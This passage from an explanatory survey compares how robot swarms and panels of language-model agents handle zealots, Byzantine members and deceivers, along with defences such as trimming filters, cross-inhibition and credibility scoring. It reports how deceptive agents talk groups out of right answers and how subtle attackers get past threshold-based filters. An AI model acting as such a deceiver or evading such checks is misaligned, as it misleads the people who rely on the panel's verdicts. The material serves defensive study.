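Another experiment added zealots to groups of 50 agents and later removed them. On a question about how to define gender, 35 zealots moved the group to the opinion it would not normally have chosen, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 zealots had no lasting effect, because the model's bias towards renewables was strong enough to bring the group back.

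Solving their equations for a large group with no bias shows that zealots must make up about 9% of all members to overturn an agreement at β = 1.5, and 24% at β = 3. A stronger pull towards the majority therefore makes an agreement harder to overturn. It also makes a wrong agreement harder for the group to abandon by itself. At β = 3, the group does so only if its members' bias towards the right answer exceeds 0.43, which is as strong as the pull of a 72% majority.

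For the software team, removing a compromised reviewer halfway through a debate may therefore not undo its influence. The bias h also measures only how strongly a model leans towards an answer, whether or not it is true. If a misleading description makes most reviewers lean towards "safe", the bias that helps them resist a zealot will also make them resist an honest objection.

### Groups that reach no answer

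*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that groups deadlocked far more often than dishonest members captured them. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one. Every agent saw all the others' proposals and reasons. A run ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, and it counted as a valid consensus only if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

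Without any adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the agents that malicious members might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though the groups had none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely agreed on an invalid number, and usually ran out of time before agreeing at all.

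*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports similar failures in settings where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm would reach agreement. Changing the temperature or allowing more time did not eliminate these failures, though filters from that theory helped. The zealots in Dhayalkar's simulations also mostly prevented agreement rather than winning the group over.

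These results seem to conflict with how easily a few agents overturned a convention, but the adversaries had different aims. Ashery's zealots all promoted one alternative, and capture needs that kind of consistency. The Byzantine agents were told to prevent agreement, which only requires keeping the others' choices apart. Their targets also started scattered over the 51 numbers from 0 to 50 and often failed to agree when left alone, while the letter players started in full agreement and had only one other option. The lack of a right answer cannot explain the difference, because the choices were arbitrary in both games and both rewarded agreement. A test with zealots that all push one number would show whether these groups also resist capture.

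### When a member argues for a wrong answer

On factual questions, a deceiver can harm a group both by voting for the wrong answer and by persuading others to do so. In a small panel, the deceiver's vote alone does a lot of harm. Three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority on 89.6% of two-option questions. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer, the other two must both be right, which happens 64% of the time.

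*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the second effect. Three agents debated for three rounds, and one argued throughout for a wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points the accuracy of the group's majority vote changed between the first round and the last. The first vote already includes the deceiver's answer, so the change reflects what happened during the discussion.

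| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

GPT-4o, the strongest of these models, was the only one whose agents agreed with the deceiver less at the end than at the beginning. Adding agents or rounds did little to protect the others. All five models are now old, and GPT-4o's result suggests that better models may be harder to talk out of a right answer.

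A newer test, in *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), still found a loss when one of three GPT-OSS-120B agents was replaced with one that deliberately answered difficult exam questions wrongly. Debate lost 8.6 points of accuracy and two other systems lost 10, while the paper's own method, which learns which agents should communicate, lost 2.9. All the figures are multiples of one-seventieth, which suggests the test had only 70 questions. Debate's loss would then be four questions larger than that of the paper's method.

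Systems that pass answers through a chain of models can give one member more influence than a vote would. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a layered ensemble, in which models in each layer read the answers from the layer before. The ensemble won 49.2% of comparisons, up from 38.1% for one of its models alone. Berdoz and colleagues note that one deceptive member is enough to cancel such gains.

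An agent can also mislead a group without meaning to. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some of three honest agents a false passage relevant to the question. They compared debate with a plain vote in which the same number of agents had read the passage. With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested. With two or three misled agents, debate was up to 24 points better. The other agents can outvote one misled agent, but a vote cannot correct a misled majority. These agents were still open to correction, unlike a majority of zealots.

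The misled agents had more influence because they disagreed with their peers more often. A peer that disagreed with a misled agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. On commonsense questions, accurate information spread further than false information. One correctly informed agent brought the group 48% to 81% of the gain that three would have brought, while one misled agent caused 25% to 28% of the loss that three would have caused. Becker and colleagues found a smaller difference on factual questions, and none for one of the models.

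### The member that is right and will not yield

Under the voter formula, a stubborn member has the same effect whether it is right or wrong, so a lone stubborn member with the right answer would also eventually win over the group. Choi and colleagues in effect created such members when they stopped agents from abandoning right answers. This raised accuracy but required knowing the answers in advance.

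Ordinary agents often give way to the majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure makes agents less likely to correct errors independently, and that a debate's success depends on whether agents can overturn a wrong consensus.

Mansuri and colleagues derived when a small correct minority grows. Let c be the probability that an agent hides its disagreement with the majority, and a the probability that it then privately adopts the majority's answer too. If it speaks up, the disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ is the rate at which reconsidering produces right answers minus the rate at which it produces wrong ones. The correct minority grows if

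(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

For example, with γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority grows if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If agents never hide it, the minority grows whenever γ is above zero.

In their experiments, forcing agents always to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them always to state their private answers helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the others already did. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and turning this reasoning off made discussion more useful.

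For the software team, a stubborn reviewer's value depends on γ, which is likely to be higher when the others can check what the reviewer reports, such as a failing test.

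## Which rules protect a group from zealots and manipulators

Swarm engineers can protect a group from zealots by choosing an update rule that limits the influence of a few stubborn members. They can also have the robots detect suspicious members and discount or remove them. Both approaches work against some attacks, but they can also make it harder for a lone member with the right answer to persuade the rest.

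### Dropping an opinion before changing it

Under cross-inhibition, an agent that hears an opposing opinion drops its own and becomes undecided. An undecided agent advertises nothing and adopts the next opinion it hears.

Suppose a swarm has 40 robots for red, 30 for blue and 30 undecided. When a red robot and a blue robot meet, the listener becomes undecided. Either robot is equally likely to be the listener, so both camps lose members at the same average rate. But undecided robots hear from red four times for every three times they hear from blue, so red recruits more of them and its lead grows. Under the voter model, robots switch camps directly and the expected lead never changes.

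Zealots work against this growth. Let z be the share of the group that are zealots on each side and u the share that are undecided. In the equations of Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, the lead of one camp over the other, when both options are equally good, grows at the rate

(u − z) × the present lead.

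When the ordinary members are evenly split, u settles at (1 − 2z)/3. If z is below one fifth, u is larger than z, so any small lead grows and the group picks a side. The group stays deadlocked only when zealots, split equally between the two sides, make up more than 40% of it.

Reina and colleagues tested the voter model and cross-inhibition on 100 Kilobots that started evenly divided between two equally good options. With 20 zealots, ten on each side, the other 80 robots could not agree within an hour under the voter model, but under cross-inhibition they quickly agreed on one option and kept to it. Four zealots were enough to leave a voter-model swarm undecided for most of the hour. With 30 zealots, the cross-inhibition swarm often reached a large majority but wavered more than once.

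Thirty zealots are fewer than the predicted limit, but that limit assumes an infinitely large swarm. According to the equations, the winning option holds 79% of the swarm when 20% are zealots, but only 66% when 30% are. In a swarm of 100 robots, a majority of 66 is small enough for chance to overturn.

Splitting zealots evenly suits an attacker who wants a deadlock, but one who wants a particular answer would put them all on one side, as with the compromised reviewer that always says "safe". The same equations then give a much lower limit. Zealots overturn an agreement on an equally good option once they exceed about 13% of the group (exactly 1 − √3/2), compared with 17% under the majority rule with two random neighbours.

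### Zealots, altered messages and independent readings

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) combines three disturbances in one model. A robot may hear a zealot, receive a message that an attacker has altered, or ignore its neighbours and read the floor for itself. Each event replaces what the robot would have heard from an ordinary neighbour.

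Let η be the share of updates that such outside information decides, and let s be the share of it that favours the better option. If a share a of the swarm holds the better option, then under the weighted voter model a changes at the rate

(1 − η) · a(1 − a) · (difference in quality) + η · (s − a).

The first term pulls the swarm towards the better option, and the second pulls *a* towards *s*. When the options are nearly equal in quality, the first term is small, so even rare outside information has a large effect.

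The experiments used simulated swarms of 100 robots and 24 trials with 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue cells. In one setting, the worse option was 92% as good as the better one and robots used outside information in 5% of updates. When about three-quarters of that information favoured the worse option, the weighted voter model left the swarm evenly split. Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority at every level of bias, though sometimes for the worse option.

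The undecided state also matters when a robot's own reading contradicts its opinion. If robots became undecided first, swarms could reach a clear majority when up to about 40% of updates used outside information. If they switched directly to the colour beneath them, the limit was about 17%.

Cross-inhibition was also faster, and its decision time hardly changed with swarm size, while the weighted voter model took longer in larger swarms. The weighted voter model sometimes looked more accurate when the options were similar, but Zakir and colleagues counted a decision as soon as 75% of the swarm agreed, and some of these majorities arose by chance and soon dissolved. With up to five options, swarms using cross-inhibition still kept large majorities when outside information was rare, but the deadlock set in sooner as options were added.

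In this model, a robot that checks the floor for itself has the same effect as a zealot that favours the same colour. A rule that weakens zealots therefore also weakens fresh evidence. Zakir and colleagues warn that the equivalence holds for averages over a large swarm and may hide differences in small or spatially divided swarms.

### The price of decisiveness

Suppose every robot supports one site and a single robot discovers another twice as good. Under the weighted voter model, the discoverer has about a 50% chance of eventually winning over the whole swarm. Under cross-inhibition, it can only make a neighbour undecided, and that neighbour then hears almost nothing but the old opinion, so the discoverer's chance in a large swarm is close to zero.

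A few zealots on each side can help free a group that is stuck on the worse option. They keep some members undecided, and supporters of the better option can recruit those members. Reina and colleagues found that a moderate disturbance removed the stable agreement on the worse option while still allowing a large majority for the better one, as did Zakir and colleagues.

Reina and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a swarm mostly gets stuck on the worse option when the two are similar, so the mistake does little harm. That is reasonable for nest sites but not for the software team, because approving an unsafe change is harmful however evenly balanced the evidence seems. The team can also pass a deadlock to a person, so it has less need for a rule that always produces a decision. Zakir and colleagues make a similar point about swarms that report to human operators, for whom a slim majority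 is a useful sign that the choice is hard.

If six of nine reviewers say "unsafe", three say "safe" and all of them follow cross-inhibition, the panel settles on "unsafe" about 86% of the time. The figure is 67% under the voter model and 89% under the majority rule with two neighbours. Like the other two rules, cross-inhibition doesn't include checking the code, so it doesn't protect against an error that most members share. Across all the splits that nine independent reviewers with 70% accuracy would produce, cross-inhibition gives the right answer about 82% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a plain vote.

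### A version for language models

A reviewer that hears a conflicting verdict could withdraw its own, re-examine the code without seeing the others' answers, and then give a new verdict. This differs from the robots' rule, under which an undecided robot adopts the next opinion it hears.

If either party to a disagreement is equally likely to withdraw, and each re-examination is independent and right with probability p, the right answer gains on average p/(1 − p) supporters for each one it loses. At p = 0.7 this ratio is 2.3, and a panel that starts with three of nine reviewers right reaches the right answer 92% of the time. If a misleading description lowers p to 0.4, a panel that starts with six of nine right does so only 28% of the time. The rule would therefore correct a shared error only if the re-examination were less exposed to that error than the first review, for example because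 the reviewer runs a test instead of rereading the description.

Nobody seems to have tested either version with language models, so these figures are predictions. Some systems have a state that resembles indecision. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) assigns each model an explicit amount of uncertainty alongside its inclination to consult each peer, to limit blind conformity. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) declares full consensus only if more than two-thirds of the agents agree and their beliefs are strong enough, and otherwise takes further steps towards agreement. Neither mechanism makes an agent give up its answer after a conflict. Somewhat encouragingly, Hussain and Nielbo found that working through a question first helps, at least where models can derive the answer.

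Cross-inhibition, the robots' original rule, may work less well for language models. *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) compared it with direct switching in equations for large swarms with zealots. Cross-inhibition did better when agents listened to one neighbour, but worse when they followed the majority of eight. Language models in a full debate read every peer's messages and respond roughly as majority followers do, so the undecided state in cross-inhibition may add little unless it sends them back to the evidence.

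A fair test would put one zealot in a panel and compare, at the same token budget, agents that withdraw and re-examine with agents that simply update. The prediction would be wrong if the re-examining agents returned to the majority's answer as often as the updating agents did.

### Discarding the extremes

When agents exchange numbers, each can discard the f highest and f lowest values before it updates. Suppose the nine reviewers estimate the chance that a change will cause a failure, and two of them are trying to block it:

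10, 12, 15, 15, 18, 20, 22, 90, 95.

All nine values average 33%. With f = 2, the filter removes 10, 12, 90 and 95, and the remaining five average 18%. The seven honest reviewers' values average 16%, so trimming cuts the manipulators' effect from 17 percentage points to 2.

If at most f values are dishonest, every value that survives the filter lies within the range of the honest ones. A dishonest value can survive at the top only if the filter has removed f values at least as high, and at least one of those must be honest. Manipulators can still move the average by choosing values inside the honest range, but they cannot move it outside that range.

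Anand and Pappas tested such a filter on copies of Llama 3.2 3B that had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Fifteen agents were honest, and each saw only the proposals from the previous round. The Byzantine agents had instructions to push some values up and others down. In classical theory, an algorithm can guarantee exact agreement among N agents, B of them Byzantine, only if N is at least 3B + 1. More than two-thirds must be honest because a Byzantine agent can tell different agents different things. In a group of three with one Byzantine agent, an honest agent cannot work out which of the other two is lying. With 15 honest agents, the condition allows up to seven Byzantine ones.

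Without the filter, the agents often failed to agree even with far fewer Byzantine agents than the limit of seven. In ten trials per setting, they agreed in 10% of trials with two Byzantine agents and 30% with four. With the filter, they agreed in every trial. The filter also kept working beyond the limit. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst possible adversary, because the adversaries in the test favoured extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated adversary could escape the filter by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' values.

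Designers rarely know how many members are dishonest, so Anand and Pappas also tested the filter with f set to six when the group had zero, two or four Byzantine agents. The filtered agents agreed in every case. With no Byzantine agents, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so part of its benefit comes from giving honest models a narrower range to converge on. In a sparser but still well-connected network, the filter added little.

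The only goal in this game was to agree, and there was no correct number. When there is a correct answer, trimming cannot fix a shared error. If a misleading description leads eight reviewers to estimate between 10% and 20%, and a ninth who has seen a test fail estimates 95%, trimming removes the only informed estimate.

Trimming also needs values that have an order, and four possible causes of a bug have no highest or lowest. With two verdicts, an agent could remove f votes from each side, but this never changes which side leads. It can also increase conformity, because removing two votes from each side turns a split of six to three into four to one, and an agent that follows majorities will respond to the majority's larger share. Removing the rarest answers doesn't require an order, but it always discards minority views.

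### Mixed groups and uninformed followers

Following a majority takes more communication than copying one neighbour, so Antonic and colleagues asked whether every member needs to do it. In their equations, some agents copied one neighbour and the others followed the majority of eight. With direct switching, 15% to 20% of the agents could copy one neighbour without lowering the average quality of the outcome. At 20%, the agents read about 18% fewer messages in each time step.

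Groups made up mostly of majority followers withstood zealots best, which seems to conflict with De Masi and colleagues' preference for the voter model. Antonic and colleagues' scoring explains some of the difference, because it favours rules that always produce a decision. They gave a deadlock the maximum penalty of 1 and a wrong choice a penalty equal to the difference in quality, which is only 0.1 when the worse option is 90% as good. The software team would penalise a wrong choice more than a deadlock, so it might prefer a different mixture. Antonic and colleagues' results also come only from equations for very large groups.

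Members with no opinion can restrain a determined minority. In fish experiments by Couzin and colleagues, a strongly opinionated minority could lead a school, but adding fish with no preference returned control to the majority. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) suggests, using a model in which two camps pull the group in different directions, that uninformed members also slow changes of direction without favouring either side. They delay the breakdown of a compromise but do not change the level of conflict at which it can no longer last. Data from ten runs with 100 Kilobots fit this account, though Colombo and colleagues call the data supportive rather than decisive.

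Uninformed members restrain a minority only if they side with the larger group. De Masi and colleagues' uninformed robots did not restrain the minority when they copied one neighbour. In a language model panel, the equivalent would be agents that have not read the code and join the larger camp. There seems to be no direct test of this. Adding them would weaken a loud zealot, but it would also strengthen any error that most of the informed reviewers share and leave a reviewer who has a failing test even more outnumbered.

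### Robots with reputations

A group can also keep a record of which members have been reliable. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), 24 robots estimated how much of a floor was white. The true share was 25%, but up to nine robots always reported 0%. The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can alter, and a program on it managed a supply of tokens.

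Robots had to spend tokens to submit estimates. The program rejected estimates too far from the group's and rewarded robots whose estimates it accepted. Every robot also received a periodic allowance, so all could take part at first, but those that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens. With nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average of nine zeros and fifteen accurate readings would be off by 9.4 points.

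The program accepted or rejected each estimate based on its distance from the group's average, which an attacker can exploit. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots that always reported 9 percentage points below the current average, just inside the permitted distance of 10. These robots dragged the estimate towards zero without being rejected. In another simulation, half of an eight-robot swarm was Byzantine at the start and pushed the estimate close to zero. When honest robots joined later and reported about 25%, the program rejected them as outliers.

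Zakir and Pacheco's team replaced the public threshold with a vote, in which each robot privately lists its suspects and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. There were fewer wrongful removals when newcomers had to contribute ten acceptable estimates before voting than when they had to contribute only one. Even then, the swarm sometimes removed honest robots. The floor had clusters of colour, so an honest robot on an unusual patch could look like a liar. Subtle liars were also harder to catch than crude ones. The robots treated three or more nearly identical reports as a sign of collusion, a test that would be risky for language models because honest copies of one model often give identical answers.

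Some reputation systems penalize robots for dissenting. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a vote passes with two-thirds of the reputation tokens, and robots that voted against the outcome lose reputation relative to the rest. This removes faulty robots over time, but a robot that is right when most others are wrong also loses influence in later votes.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* describes the closest tested system for language models, which rewards quality instead of agreement. A judge model grades the group's answer and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Agents that contributed most to a bad answer lose the most credibility, and a coordinator uses the credibility scores on later questions. In teams with three adversaries and two honest agents, the scores raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%.

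A majority vote still did better on that mathematics test, partly because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer. The scores also depend on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut Qwen's accuracy by 54%. With a good judge, this kind of reputation could help when most agents make the same error, because a lone agent with the right answer can gain credibility while the majority loses it. But a judge that reliably recognises right answers might do better answering the questions itself, as the paper acknowledges.

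### One right reviewer against eight

Suppose a misleading description has persuaded eight of nine reviewers that a change is safe, and the ninth knows it is not. All nine are honest and can change their minds, and they update one at a time until they agree. The table shows the chance that they agree on the right answer.

| How reviewers respond to disagreement | Right answer wins |
|---|---|
| Majority rule with two random neighbours | 0% |
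| Cross-inhibition | 0.4% |
| Voter model | 11% |
| Withdraw and re-examine, right 40% of the time | 1.3% |
| Withdraw and re-examine, right 70% of the time | 57% |
| Withdraw and re-examine, right 95% of the time | 95% |

Of the three robot rules, the voter model is the least resistant to zealots and gives the lone reviewer the best chance. The two go together because these rules respond only to how many agents hold an opinion, so anything that stops one stubborn liar from converting a group also stops one honest discoverer. The last three rows differ because the outcome depends on what the reviewers find when they look again.

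Minorities in real debates are right often enough for this to matter. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran two-round debates among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 686 of them, and the single dissenter was right in 175 of those, about a quarter. Always siding with the dissenter would therefore lower accuracy. Asking GPT-4o to read the debate and decide also lowered it, because GPT-4o overturned 94 right majorities and only 70 wrong ones.

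He and colleagues then trained a small statistical program on 22 features of the debates, such as whether the dissenter introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. The program overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points out of a possible 10. They tuned its threshold separately for each set of questions; with a single threshold, the gain fell to 1.1 points. The program did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were correct. In those debates, a dissenter could point to a specific arithmetic mistake.

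A group should look for a correct dissenter before discussion begins. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that disagreement among separate first answers was a strong sign of where a panel was likely to be wrong, and that a single round of debate erased it. The software team could therefore let any reviewer attach a test to its first verdict, and a program would run that test before the other reviewers update their verdicts. A filter on the verdicts would then limit a zealot's ability to sway the group by repetition, without blocking a failing test. A zealot could also attach a misleading test, but the other reviewers could read and run it themselves.
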